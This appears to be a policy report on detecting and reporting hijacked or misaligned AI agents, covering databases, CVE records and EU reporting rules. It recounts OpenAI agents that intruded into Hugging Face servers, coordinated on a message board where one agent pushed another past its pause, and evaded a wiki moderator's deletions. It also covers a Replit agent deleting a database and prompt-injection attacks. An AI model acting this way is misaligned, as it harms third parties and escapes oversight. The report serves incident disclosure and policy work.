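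OpenAI notified Hugging Face nine days after its agents ran the first command on Hugging Face's servers. It gave notice very quickly once it realized its agents were responsible. Most of the delay came before that, and some of it was avoidable. Sabin reports that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. Another team had seen an agent using an improvised message board in late May. A notification deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would not have applied during those weeks.

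The established reporting regimes worked well for the software flaws in the incident. OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, about the flaws its agents had exploited and helped to check the patches, and one of the flaws became CVE-2026-66384. There was no comparable channel for reporting the agents' decision to use the flaws. According to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI itself first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and later as models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

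The second incident was less harmful, but the public took much longer to learn of it. On 24 May, OpenAI agents began posting lists of links on DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers. A moderator removed the lists as spam on 2 June, according to a timeline by Willison. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. They used the site to exchange answers and ways around their restrictions, and they reportedly created backup pages to escape the moderator's deletions.

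Outside researchers, not OpenAI's monitoring, brought the German wiki edits to light. Stan (2026) reports in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found the edits in late August while searching the web for signs of stray agents. OpenAI officials had already known about the activity for weeks. The news came out on 4 September, 94 days after the moderator's first clean-up.

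An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and wouldn't have belonged in a report on that incident. The company also disputed the word "hacking", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*. The objection had some merit because anybody could edit the wiki and the agents had permission to use the web, though a moderator still had to delete thousands of edits.

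Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents but none for an event like this. On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months. By then, outside researchers had found traces of the agents on more websites (Fortune, 2026).

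### What a victim can tell

Hugging Face was unusually well equipped to investigate, with a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, AI tools to analyse it and outside forensic specialists. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion. But the disclosure referred throughout to an "attacker", who might have been using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one, and the company reported the matter to the police. That was the sensible reading of the evidence, but it was wrong on the most important point, because nobody had intended an attack.

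The server logs could not have corrected the mistake because they recorded only what the agents did. A criminal's agents, a company's hijacked agents and a company's stray agents could all have done the same things. Finding the cause required records of what the agents had read and how they had reasoned about it, which only OpenAI had. The wiki's moderator had even less information and took the agents for spammers.

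A firm whose own agent misbehaves is better placed to find the cause, but sometimes only slightly. Kumar and colleagues describe a coding agent from Replit that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A planted comment in a file could have caused the same deletion, and a company that hadn't kept a copy of what its agent read couldn't rule that out.

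The two kinds of incident can also be hard to distinguish in principle. During the Hugging Face intrusion, one agent recognised that running code on the company's systems was probably unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI's technical report lists such messages among the things that led its models away from their assigned goals. The mechanism resembles indirect prompt injection, because an agent followed outside text against the wishes of the company running it, but here a fellow agent wrote the text. A reporting rule that defines hijacking by its mechanism might cover the episode, but one that requires a malicious person, as the Cyber Resilience Act does for exploited vulnerabilities, would not.

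A duty to report only hijackings would be hard to apply. The outside victim usually can't know whether the duty applies. The firm that ran the agent may be able to find out, but it has little reason to hurry if an unexplained malfunction requires no report. If the deadline starts only when someone establishes that planted text was the cause, it may never start for a firm with poor records.

A rule could instead require a report based on what the agent did, such as entering another company's systems or destroying records without permission, and let the company report the cause later. The GDPR already works this way for personal data. Such a rule would also cover ordinary mistakes, so it would need a threshold of harm or access to exclude trivial ones.

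Hijackings are more urgent than blunders because they spread. An attacker who has emptied one firm's database can send the same email to the other 300 customers, while a blunder normally happens once. The OpenAI incidents weaken this contrast, since agents passed methods of escape to one another and similar agents left traces on one website after another. The cause of an incident is therefore a poor test of whether to report it, although establishing the cause is still essential for deciding whom to warn and what to tell them.

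### How far the cases can be trusted

In every hijacking here, an agent read text from strangers while it had access to something valuable. The suppliers could have restricted that access even without making the model harder to fool. Outsiders discovered nearly all of the flaws and incidents. Independent researchers found all seven hijacking flaws, Hugging Face detected the break-in to its servers, and two people searching the web exposed the activity on the wiki.

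That pattern may reflect how cases become public more than how often suppliers find problems themselves. A supplier can find a flaw in its agent and fix it without disclosing it. Aim, Capsule and Zenity all sell security for AI systems, so their researchers also have commercial reasons to choose well-known products and describe the results dramatically. The retailer's supplier, a small company with 301 customers, would attract much less attention from them.

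The publicly known cases of real hijackings are an even more selective sample. The Cline package appeared in a public registry and the OpenAI agents' edits on a public website, so strangers could examine both. They could not have examined an email sent from a retailer's inbox. Some reported cases can't be checked. The Next Web describes a purchasing agent that attackers manipulated into approving $5 million of fraudulent orders, but it names neither the company nor a source. If the story is true, the hijacking cost far more than Cline's, and other companies have no way to learn from it.

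These cases are too few to show how often a reported hijacking gets a CVE number. Practice was inconsistent even within one corporate group. Microsoft assigned numbers to two hijackings, but its subsidiary GitHub didn't assign one to a hijacking report it had paid for. Practice is also changing. Guan's reports predate both OpenAI's bounty for hijacked agents and Anthropic's appointment as a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), and a researcher who sent Anthropic the same report today might get a number for it.

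## What public databases record

The cases that became public show that hijackings can do real damage, but not how often they do. Public databases are broader, collecting hundreds or thousands of AI incidents and software flaws, but on hijacking they cover researchers' discoveries far more thoroughly than victims' losses.

### How the Agent Incident Registry works

The most useful database for this purpose is the Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues compiled from events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. They searched 17 types of source, including older incident databases, CVE records, security researchers' write-ups, news stories and court records, and found 602 candidates. After merging 115 duplicates, they had 487 records.

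The team included an event only after opening at least one source and copying out a sentence that confirmed it. This shows that somebody made the claim, but not that the claim is true, because nobody reran the attacks. The team excluded another 52 leads from all its figures because it could not open a source for any of them.

The registry covers events in which an agent acted, an attacker targeted an agent, or a person acted on an AI system's output. It also covers security tests of agents. It excludes deepfakes, biased decisions and jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text. One record can cover a whole campaign. The unauthorised Cline package, downloaded about 4,000 times, counts once, as does an attack that a researcher tried only on a test account.

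Kumar and colleagues distinguish realised harm from demonstrations such as EchoLeak. They separately record whether each event became public as an attack observed in the wild, an agent failure with no attacker involved, a flaw that a researcher disclosed to the supplier, or a research demonstration.

| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
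| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

### Why 38% is not a risk estimate

The 38% in the bottom row depends almost entirely on the mix of events that the team found, so it doesn't measure how often agent incidents cause harm or how dangerous agents are. The public usually hears about an attack in the wild because it hurt somebody, while researchers try hard to avoid causing harm. If researchers had disclosed another 199 flaws with the same results, the share would have fallen to 27% without any agent becoming safer.

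A risk estimate also needs a denominator, such as the number of agents in use or tasks they carried out. The 184 harmful events would imply a much lower risk if they came from ten million agents than if they came from a thousand. The registry has no such figure. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the website that hosts the data, states that "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked," and Kumar and colleagues explicitly reject using their counts to estimate failure rates or compare suppliers.

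One publisher can substantially change the share of records that involve harm. The registry includes 44 records about physical machines that run without generative AI, and 43 of them are among the 184 harmful events. The more relevant group is the 336 records in which a generative system acted as an agent, of which 81 (24%) involve realised harm. But 75 of the 336 come from a single security research site, Embrace The Red, and none of those involves realised harm. Without that site the share is 31%, and without the ten largest sources it is 40%. When a researcher publishes flaws that have not caused harm, the share falls and agents look less harmful by this measure.

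The labels behind these totals are somewhat uncertain. One curator made or settled the original labels. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so nobody knows how often two people working separately would agree. In 113 records, it was debatable whether the agent had acted or had some other role.

Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, and they acknowledge that this could affect which events they collected and how they labelled them. A seller of such products benefits if agents look dangerous, and including 285 disclosures and demonstrations makes the catalogue look fuller. But the strict rule for realised harm works against that interest, because it keeps nearly all of those 285 out of the harm figures. Outsiders can check the team's decisions against the linked sources, though the team had not yet set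 up its planned independent process for corrections when it froze the data.

For anyone deciding what to do about hijacking, the registry's biggest gap is missing information about safeguards and access. The sources for 390 of the 487 events don't establish whether a safeguard held, and every record lists the agent's access to tools as "unknown". Restricting access is the most dependable way to limit a hijacking, but the registry can't show how often anyone had tried it.

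### How many recorded hijackings did harm

Kumar and colleagues give no figure for realised hijackings, but their tables imply a rough upper limit of 47. A hijacking requires a generative agent that acts, so only the 81 harmful records in the smaller group could qualify. It also requires an attacker, which rules out the 34 of those records that are failures without one.

The true number of recorded cases is probably well below 47, because the 47 also include people who deliberately used agents to attack others, and malicious add-ons that didn't need to plant any instructions. At least one record does belong, because it describes an exposed release token that somebody used to publish an unauthorised package version, which matches the Cline case. The registry lists it as a responsible disclosure, presumably because Adnan Khan had reported the flaw before the attack. A search only for attacks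 in the wild would therefore miss it, although it is the best-documented actual hijacking of 2026.

The registry classifies each event by how it began and has a category for indirect prompt injection, so a more exact count is possible. Enkrypt AI offers the records as data files but asks people to contact it before reusing them. The count would still be approximate, because the starting points of 113 records fit none of the named categories.

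It would also miss any hijackings that nobody recognised. Some of the 87 harmful failures recorded without an adversary could be hijackings, and their sources would not show it.

### Finding hijackings in the general AI databases

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public and covers harm from every kind of AI. Atherton (2026) reports on the database's site that it added 148 incidents between May and July, bringing its numbering to 1618. Editors sometimes work through a backlog on one subject, and that quarter's additions included a cluster of reports from Kosovo. A sudden rise in the count may therefore reflect what the editors were reviewing more than a rise in actual incidents.

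Few of the incidents in the AI Incident Database are hijackings. TechRound (2026) reports that 179 of the 346 cases the database logged in 2025 involved deepfakes. Users can browse by the type of system involved, but that doesn't separate hijackings from other misuse. For example, the *AI agent systems* page lists an espionage campaign in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state allegedly used Claude Code to automate most of its work. The attackers were the agent's users and had jailbroken it themselves, so this wasn't a hijacking.

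The largest collection is the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which listed about 17,600 events in mid-September 2026. Software groups news articles about the same event, and AI writes a short explanation of whether each article describes an incident or only a hazard. This is roughly the distinction between realised and demonstrated hijackings. But these classifications are wrong often enough that the monitor's hijacking entries can't be used to count victims.

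Several "incidents" in the OECD's database are researchers' tests. The OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity used a malicious calendar invitation to hijack an AI browser. The entry's explanation treats this as "direct harm". The OECD's *PromptFix Attacks Expose Critical Vulnerabilities in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) finds harm to users on the grounds that researchers' tests had succeeded. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) classes flaws in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and a Salesforce product as realised harm because data had left the system. No victim of the Copilot Studio flaw is known, so the data exposed through it was probably the researchers' own.

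The labels can also differ between articles on the same subject. When OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection might never go away, the monitor classified one article about the admission as describing actual harm and another as describing only plausible harm (OECD, *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI*, 2025). The OECD warns users not to treat the monitor's information as its own official view.

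Pustozerova and colleagues infer that attacks on agents are increasing, partly from a chart that combines the OECD's totals with another researcher's labels for agents and security. But the line would also rise if journalists wrote more about researchers' demonstrations, which weakens the chart as evidence that hijackings are becoming more common. The paper also observes that few attacks have been documented in the field, which fits better with more coverage than with more attacks.

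The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's reports by cause, type of risk and severity. This helps sort the reports but doesn't add independent evidence, so anyone who added the two totals together would count the same events twice.

Two other resources are better for learning about attacks than for counting them. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, collects flaws in AI systems. MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques attackers use against AI and is modelled on the better-known catalogue for ordinary hacking. ATLAS has an entry for indirect prompt injection, where users can find related case studies, but these include researchers' exercises as well as real attacks.

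*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers a different kind of incident. It lists 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions, for example by knowingly exceeding its instructions and hiding that it had done so. It wouldn't normally include a case in which a planted email fooled an agent.

| Database | What it counts | Size | Can a user find realised hijackings? |
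|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Incident Registry | Public events involving agents | 487 records, September 2026 | Mostly, by combining the fields for cause and harm |
| AI Incident Database | Reported harm or near-harm from any AI | Numbering reached 1618 in July 2026 | Only by reading the reports |
| OECD monitor | Events in news articles | About 17,600, September 2026 | No; it labels some demonstrations as harm |
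| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database's reports, reclassified | Follows the AI Incident Database | Only by reading the reports |
| AVID | Flaws in AI systems | Not a tally of events | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques, with case studies | Not a tally of events | A few, among the case studies |
| METR's list | Agents knowingly defying their users | 44 cases | No |

All of these databases depend on somebody making an event public. The researcher's test of the retailer's email agent might appear in several of them, because the researcher would publish it. The leak of 4,000 customers' orders would appear if a journalist heard about it. The deleted contracts would probably not appear in any of them.

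### AI flaws in the CVE list

The CVE list records flaws, not victims, so it can't show how many hijackings have done harm. It could show how many products have a known hijacking flaw if there were a reliable way to identify those records.

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, tried to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 automatically. One language model proposed a class for each record and another criticised the choice. The classes were flaws unrelated to AI, ordinary flaws in the software supply chain for AI, and "adversarial AI", meaning attacks on how an AI system itself behaves. The system then sorted the adversarial flaws using a classification from the American standards institute NIST.

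About 1.57% of the records concerned AI. Ordinary flaws in AI software made up 1.05% of all records, or roughly 1,340, and adversarial flaws made up 0.52%, or about 670. The 670 would include hijacking flaws, along with attacks such as poisoning a model's training data. Disclosures with adversarial implications increased from 2024 onward.

Maugeri's abstract gives no error rate, and even a small one would matter for such a rare class. If the system wrongly put one in every 400 unrelated flaws into the adversarial class, about 315 of the 670 records there would be false. The system could also have missed many real adversarial flaws, because CVE descriptions can be as brief as EchoLeak's single sentence. Maugeri recommends looking at the full advisories and other linked material. The finding that ordinary flaws outnumber adversarial ones is plausible, but the 0.52% is only a rough estimate.

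Reading advisories in full gives a clearer picture. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues searched GitHub's security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for words such as "llm" and "claude". Of the 295 advisories they found, 260 affected software that has language models built in or is commonly used alongside them. Two of the researchers separately read a random 100 of the 260 and classified them using a list of AI risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit.

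Eighteen of the 100 advisories involved prompt injection. In ten of those 18, the system also had what OWASP calls excessive agency, meaning more freedom or access than was safe. Excessive agency is the part of a hijacking flaw that a supplier can fix permanently. These cases are hard to find by searching the advisories' data fields, because no field indicates that a language model was involved. The most common weakness labels on the 18 were command injection, on five, and cross-site scripting (running a script in another person's browser), on four. These labels describe the code accurately but don't show that the attack went through a model.

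### Counting the records labelled CWE-1427

A quick way to estimate how many prompt injection vulnerabilities have been recorded is to count the CVE records labelled CWE-1427. The public vulnerability database GCVE showed 19 such records in mid-October 2026, and the database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre, showed 29 in mid-November. If the two databases cover the same records, the total grew by about half in a month.

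Even 29 is almost certainly too low. In a sample of 100 of Shifat's 260 advisories, 18 involved prompt injection. That rate implies about 47 among all 260, with a range of about 30 to 70, and those advisories came only from GitHub and from a period that ended in January. The comparison is rough, because some advisories have no CVE number and the 18 include direct injections. But it would be very surprising if the whole CVE list contained fewer injection flaws ten months later than one website's advisories did.

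The label misses flaws for several reasons. MITRE published it only in late 2024 and advises filing some indirect injections under other entries. A CNA may prefer a more familiar label, as Microsoft did when it filed EchoLeak under command injection. Many hijacking flaws never get a CVE number, including the three for which Aonan Guan received bounties.

The label also appears on flaws that aren't hijackings. In one November record, a logged-in user can make a chat assistant reveal its hidden instructions, which is a direct injection. The tracking site vuln.today lists 17 flaws under CWE-1427, including one in Johnson Controls building-management software that lets an attacker trick a program into loading the wrong file. That flaw doesn't involve language models. The correct label is almost certainly CWE-427, for unsafe search paths, and somebody seems to have typed an extra digit.

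Other records fit the definition exactly. Vibe-Trading, an open-source financial agent, would run commands with full control of the machine, without requiring a person's approval, if an attacker planted instructions in a document or web page it read. A GitLab record describes text that could make an agent run commands in another user's name. A GitLab employee found that flaw and the company assigned the record its number, so suppliers do sometimes publish hijacking flaws without being forced to by outsiders.

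As in the registry, a single publisher strongly influences the count. The security firm VulnCheck assigned six of ten CWE-1427 records that CNAs published between August and November. If VulnCheck changed how it labels flaws, the count could rise or fall sharply without any change in the number of flaws.

### How often attackers use the flaws they could use

None of the ten records in this small sample shows evidence of a real attack. CISA had assessed nine of them and listed active exploitation for none. According to the tracker, none of its 17 entries is in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Harm also appears rare in the registry, which has two harmful cases among 199 responsible disclosures.

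Attackers ignore most flaws of every kind, so these low numbers don't make hijacking flaws unusual. The Decoder's *AI finds plenty of security flaws* reports confirmed exploitation of 14 flaws, or 1.3% of a set that AI tools had discovered, about the rate for vulnerabilities in general. *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, from the security company Expel, reports some evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of more than 1,250 CVE records for AI products. The registry's 1% is close to those rates, although the three figures use different definitions of an attack. The 1% may also leave out some later attacks, because the registry can give them their own records.

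Many of the labelled records are also very new. The Decoder reports that half of the flaws that attackers exploit have their first confirmed attack more than 80 days after disclosure. There has been little time for a confirmed attack on a flaw published in November 2026.

Evidence that a flaw has been exploited is harder to find for hijackings than for ordinary attacks, which makes their recorded rates difficult to compare. When criminals exploit a known flaw in a web server, security companies can often recognise the attempt from its network traffic. A planted email looks like any other email until somebody reads it, and the agent then does things it has permission to do. Even if the recorded rates were the same, the real rate could be higher for hijackings.

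### Why so few recorded victims could mean three things

The databases show that many products have had hijacking flaws and that researchers keep finding more, but they record very few confirmed victims. That could be because attackers rarely exploit these flaws, because victims don't notice, or because those who notice have no duty to report it.

Public databases can't show how often AI agents are hijacked, because very different numbers of attacks can produce the same number of records. Suppose attackers hijack agents at 1,000 companies in a year. If one company in five notices that something went wrong, one in four of those traces the problem to planted text, and one in ten of those makes it public, the databases gain five records. They would also gain five if attackers hijacked agents at only five companies and every company noticed the problem, traced it and made it public.

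The registry's 87 harmful failures without an adversary show that some people publicise an agent's visible disasters even when no law requires it. If attackers were constantly making agents wipe databases, many of the victims would probably have complained in public too, even if they blamed the agent. The scarcity of such reports is therefore moderately good evidence against widespread destructive hijackings. It is much weaker evidence against quiet theft, because an agent that forwards a few files and then finishes its normal work leaves its owner with no visible problem to report.

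Other evidence could distinguish between these explanations. If attackers rarely bother, scans of the web and of company inboxes should find few malicious planted instructions. If victims don't notice, auditors who review old agent logs should find hijackings that the companies missed. If victims are keeping quiet, a confidential survey of companies or their insurers should turn up cases that no database records.

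Mandatory reporting would help mainly by covering cases that nobody publishes. The registry's data end six days before the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began to require manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities, so they don't show any of its effects. Those reports aren't public, but if ENISA published even a yearly total of those involving hijacked agents, that would be the first count that didn't depend on who chose to publish.

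## Who should report and what a report should contain

A leak like the retailer's can appear in statistics only after somebody notices it, finds the cause and tells the people who need to know. None of the companies involved can easily do all of this, because the retailer has the attacker's email, the supplier has the list of other customers, and the model developer may have the fullest record of what the model read and wrote.

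### What each party can see and do

Besides those three, the leak involves the employee who relies on the agent to answer the mail (the user) and the companies that run the attacker's and the retailer's email services (the hosts of the planted text).

| Party | Can it detect the hijacking? | Can it fix the problem? | What evidence does it hold? | Can it warn the other 300 firms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
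| Model developer | Rarely, from a single request | It can make the model harder to hijack | The model's inputs and outputs, if it keeps them | Only through the supplier |
| Supplier | Yes, if it runs and monitors the agent | Yes, by restricting the database login | Versions, settings and, for a hosted agent, logs | Yes |
| Retailer | Yes, from the sent folder or a complaint | Only by cutting the agent's access | The planted email and the victims' names | No, because it doesn't know who they are |
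| User | Sometimes | No | Whatever appeared on the screen | No |
| Host of the planted text | It can find the text but not its effect | It can delete or block the text | The original text and the sender's account details | Only those that received the same text |

Users are unreliable reporters because a hijacked agent's final reply may show no sign of the attack, as in most of the Gray Swan scenarios.

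Hosts could contribute more. If an attacker sent the same email to 200 firms that shared a mail provider, the provider might spot the repetition before any of the firms noticed a leak. A host may also have the only copy of the planted text once the attacker has deleted it. In Aonan Guan's attacks, GitHub hosted the planted comments and also supplied one of the hijacked agents. Usually, though, the host has no connection with the agent and can't tell whether any agent followed the planted instructions.

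*Acting with AI* (2026) explains why the evidence is so scattered. When someone asks a chatbot to draft an email, they see the draft and decide whether to send it. An agent's actions follow a longer, branching chain of causes that may be opaque to both user and developer. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that responsibility in such systems is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs". That is too pessimistic for the retailer's leak. Getting three companies to put the logs and the planted email together is hard, but once they have, it is fairly clear who could have prevented what.

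### Whom the existing rules make responsible

Under the CVE rules, a supplier that is a CNA decides first whether to assign a number to a flaw in its product. A CNA considering a flaw in another supplier's product should make a good-faith effort to tell that supplier. But the CVE Program lets a CNA of last resort skip this step when the supplier isn't a CNA, so the retailer's small supplier could learn of a flaw in its own agent from the public list. A supplier that is a CNA must publish its vulnerability information where anyone can read it without registering. The other 300 firms could find a warning there, but nobody has to send it to them.

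Under the GDPR, the retailer is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the customers' data. A supplier that hosts the agent is normally a processor, which handles the data on the retailer's behalf. If the supplier notices the leak first, it must tell the retailer without undue delay. It doesn't have to assess the risk before doing so, because that is the retailer's job. If the attack has leaked data from several firms, the supplier must tell each of them. It doesn't have to warn firms whose data is still safe, although they would benefit most from a warning.

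Regulators could fill part of that gap. The EDPB's *Template for personal data breach notification* (2026) includes fields for whether other parties, such as processors, were involved, and for their names and contact details. If five firms named the same supplier, the authorities could ask it about its other customers. But the five firms might report to authorities in different countries, and the first report alone would not show a pattern.

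Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer, here the supplier, must warn affected users and, where appropriate, all users. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's guide *CRA reporting obligations* describes this as a risk-based duty that doesn't require public disclosure. If all 301 firms have the same unrestricted login by default, the supplier could hardly argue that a general warning was inappropriate. If the retailer turned on that access itself, the supplier might reasonably warn only the retailer.

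The AI Act divides responsibility among more companies. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's model, the Act regulates the model and the system separately. The model's provider, the agent's provider and the deployer can be three separate companies with different duties. For a high-risk system, the agent's provider must report serious incidents to the authorities, and a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider first (Article 26(5)). An ordinary customer service agent isn't high-risk, so neither duty applies to the retailer's leak.

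### Where the duties overlap and where they stop

If the supplier's agent is a product covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the leak leads to at least two reports, one from the retailer to a data protection authority and one from the supplier to a security response team and ENISA. The model's developer might have to file a third. According to Applus+ Laboratories' *Cyber Resilience Act Reporting Obligations*, when attackers exploit a flaw in a component, the product's manufacturer must report it, and so must the component's manufacturer if the component has been placed on the market. A model that the supplier installs as part of its agent might count as a component, but it is less clear whether a model on the developer's own servers would.

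Each of these reports adds information, because the retailer knows whose data leaked and the supplier knows which versions have the flaw. But the reports go to different authorities, so someone has to recognise that they describe the same attack. A shared reference number, which the retailer could pass to the supplier and the supplier to the developer, would make that much easier.

The more serious problem is that the retailer may not have to tell its supplier about the attack. The GDPR requires the retailer to notify an authority, but not its supplier, and the supplier's deadline under the Cyber Resilience Act starts only when the supplier learns of the attack. A retailer that cuts off the agent, notifies the authority and quietly switches to another product may have met all its obligations, and the other 300 firms will hear nothing. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to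 inform the provider, but deployers of ordinary agents have no equivalent duty unless their contract with the supplier includes one.

Even a supplier that knows about the leak may not have to warn anyone else. An agent that runs entirely on the supplier's servers generally falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act, and under the GDPR the supplier needs to tell only the firms whose data leaked. When a researcher demonstrates the attack on a test copy, neither law requires a warning.

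### Should the main duty fall on the supplier or the deployer?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a principle from the economics of accidents, that liability should rest with whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. For the retailer's agent, that party is mostly the supplier. If the supplier's engineers needed three working days to restrict the database login, and each of the 301 firms needed half a day to do the same for itself, the supplier's fix would replace about 150 days of work.

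The case for requiring the supplier to report is similar. The supplier has the customer list and can recognise when complaints from several firms describe one attack. Authorities would also receive one informed report instead of hundreds of partial ones.

But a supplier may lose customers if it reports a hijacking, and it may not be ready to handle one. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that 36% of AI vendors had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Among model providers, 48% had a disclosure programme that covered AI flaws, compared with 17% of other AI vendors. The retailer's supplier is in the less prepared group. If the agent runs on the retailer's own computers, the supplier may not have the logs.

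The deployer knows more about the damage. Only the retailer can say what its contracts were worth or whose order history is sensitive. The retailer also decides how much the agent can do, and if it ignored the supplier's advice and gave the agent access to everything, it could most easily have prevented the leak. A reporting duty on deployers would also cover agents that companies build for themselves, which have no outside supplier.

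However, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, although they customise the systems for the settings where harm occurs. A clothing shop can see from its sent folder that 4,000 records have been sent out. It probably can't tell whether the model, the login or its own settings were at fault, and it has no way to contact the other 300 firms.

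Some of this argument is about who should pay for the damage, which is a separate question. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that when several parties can reduce a risk, exempting one of them from liability encourages that party to neglect the risk. If only suppliers were liable, retailers would have less reason to limit their agents' access. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests dividing liability. The agent's provider would be liable for actions beyond the agent's authorised scope and for failing to keep required logs. The account holder would be liable for deliberate misuse and for knowingly overriding required warnings.

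Under that division, the supplier would probably pay for much of the retailer's leak. If only the supplier had to report, it would have a strong reason to keep quiet, so a second company needs to know enough to contradict it. The retailer could be required to tell the supplier within a day or two what the agent did, without having to establish why. The supplier would then investigate, report to the authorities, warn its customers and send the planted text to the model developer. If the supplier didn't confirm within a fixed time that it was taking these steps, the retailer would go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

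This arrangement gives most of the work to the supplier, which is better able to do it, but doesn't rely on the supplier to discover or admit the leak. A company that built its own agent would do both jobs.

### Warning other suppliers

The supplier can warn its own customers, but agents from other suppliers may obey the same email. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They found that recipients don't share reports by default. They also found little evidence that developers share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. The person who found the flaw has to contact each recipient separately.

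The forms make reporting tedious. OpenAI's security form has seven fields and MITRE ATLAS's has 53, and they overlap only partly. Most forms ask for the model's name and little else about it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the version, the mode, the product used to reach the model, and the location. This is consistent with the hijacking experiments, in which the same model resisted every attack in one setting but not in another.

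FLARE-AI is also the name of a prototype for a shared form, developed with feedback from 49 experts at 32 organisations. The form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. Early on, reporters say whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether a malicious person could use it, and their answers determine which questions follow. The system then sends a single machine-readable report to whichever developers, agencies and databases the reporter chooses. If the reporter names a model, the system adds that model's developer to the suggested recipients.

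A researcher whose planted email works on four models could therefore notify all four developers at once. But FLARE-AI doesn't produce the reports that regulators require, and Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether it leads to more reports or quicker fixes. They also acknowledge that larger organisations will find it easier to connect their systems. Small suppliers, which most need outside help, may be the last to join.

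*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a way to reach companies that the reporter doesn't know about. A coordination centre would label each report, and companies would subscribe to the labels that concern them. For example, Meta could subscribe to the labels for its Llama models, and a small supplier could subscribe to the label for the model it uses. The centre would have to check its subscribers, because attackers could otherwise sign up to receive working attacks.

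*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* recommends a simpler measure that needs no new organisation. Companies selling AI applications would either forward relevant reports to the model's provider or disclose whose AI services they use. If the retailer's supplier disclosed this, a researcher could contact the provider without waiting for the supplier to answer.

### What the 23 experts propose

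The most detailed proposal for what a report on a hijacked agent should contain is a September 2026 paper that Anastasia Pustozerova and Kathrin Grosse wrote as editorial authors. They had input from 23 experts in universities and industry, who are named as co-authors. Each expert contributed on their own speciality, and the paper describes no questionnaire, interviews or method for settling disagreements. It also states that authorship doesn't imply endorsement of every part, so it doesn't show that all 23 experts agree on any particular field in the report.

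The proposal lists 17 elements for a report. Several cover the agent's context, meaning all the text available to the model while it works. For the retailer's agent, that includes the supplier's standing instructions, the planted email and the orders the agent looked up. Investigators need the messages, the model's written reasoning and the source of each piece of outside data. The context may disappear when the task ends, so the software has to save it before then.

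A report should cover the agent's memory separately, because its contents may have changed since the attack. Pustozerova and colleagues propose recording what the agent read from memory and wrote to it, and saving a full copy if the agent can edit the memory. An investigator could then find instructions that an attacker had left there for later, as in Zenity's attack on Amazon's platform.

The report would list the tools available to the agent and the ones it used, with the exact inputs and responses. It would also record whose permissions the agent was using. An agent that uses an employee's login leaves different traces from one with its own account, and an investigator might blame the employee for what the agent did. The report would also include the delegation chain, which shows who or what started the task and every later handover, including those between agents.

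Autonomy appears twice in the list, once for what the design allowed and once for what the agent did. Suppose the retailer's agent is supposed to ask a person before sending an attachment. If an employee approved the file of customer records without looking, the retailer may need a better approval screen. If the agent sent the file without asking, the supplier needs to fix a fault. The paper makes the same distinction for tools and for systems made of several agents. This is one of the proposal's best ideas, because comparing the two records often shows which limit failed.

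The paper's list of fields includes authentication tokens, the digital keys an agent uses to reach other services, so that investigators can trace the agent's actions. This field needs more care than the paper gives it, because a report containing a working token would be dangerous, as Cline's experience with a forgotten token shows. An identifier for the token would be enough to trace it.

The list also has no separate entry for the exact model version or for how often the attack works when repeated. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which elements should be compulsory, and they warn against too much administrative work.

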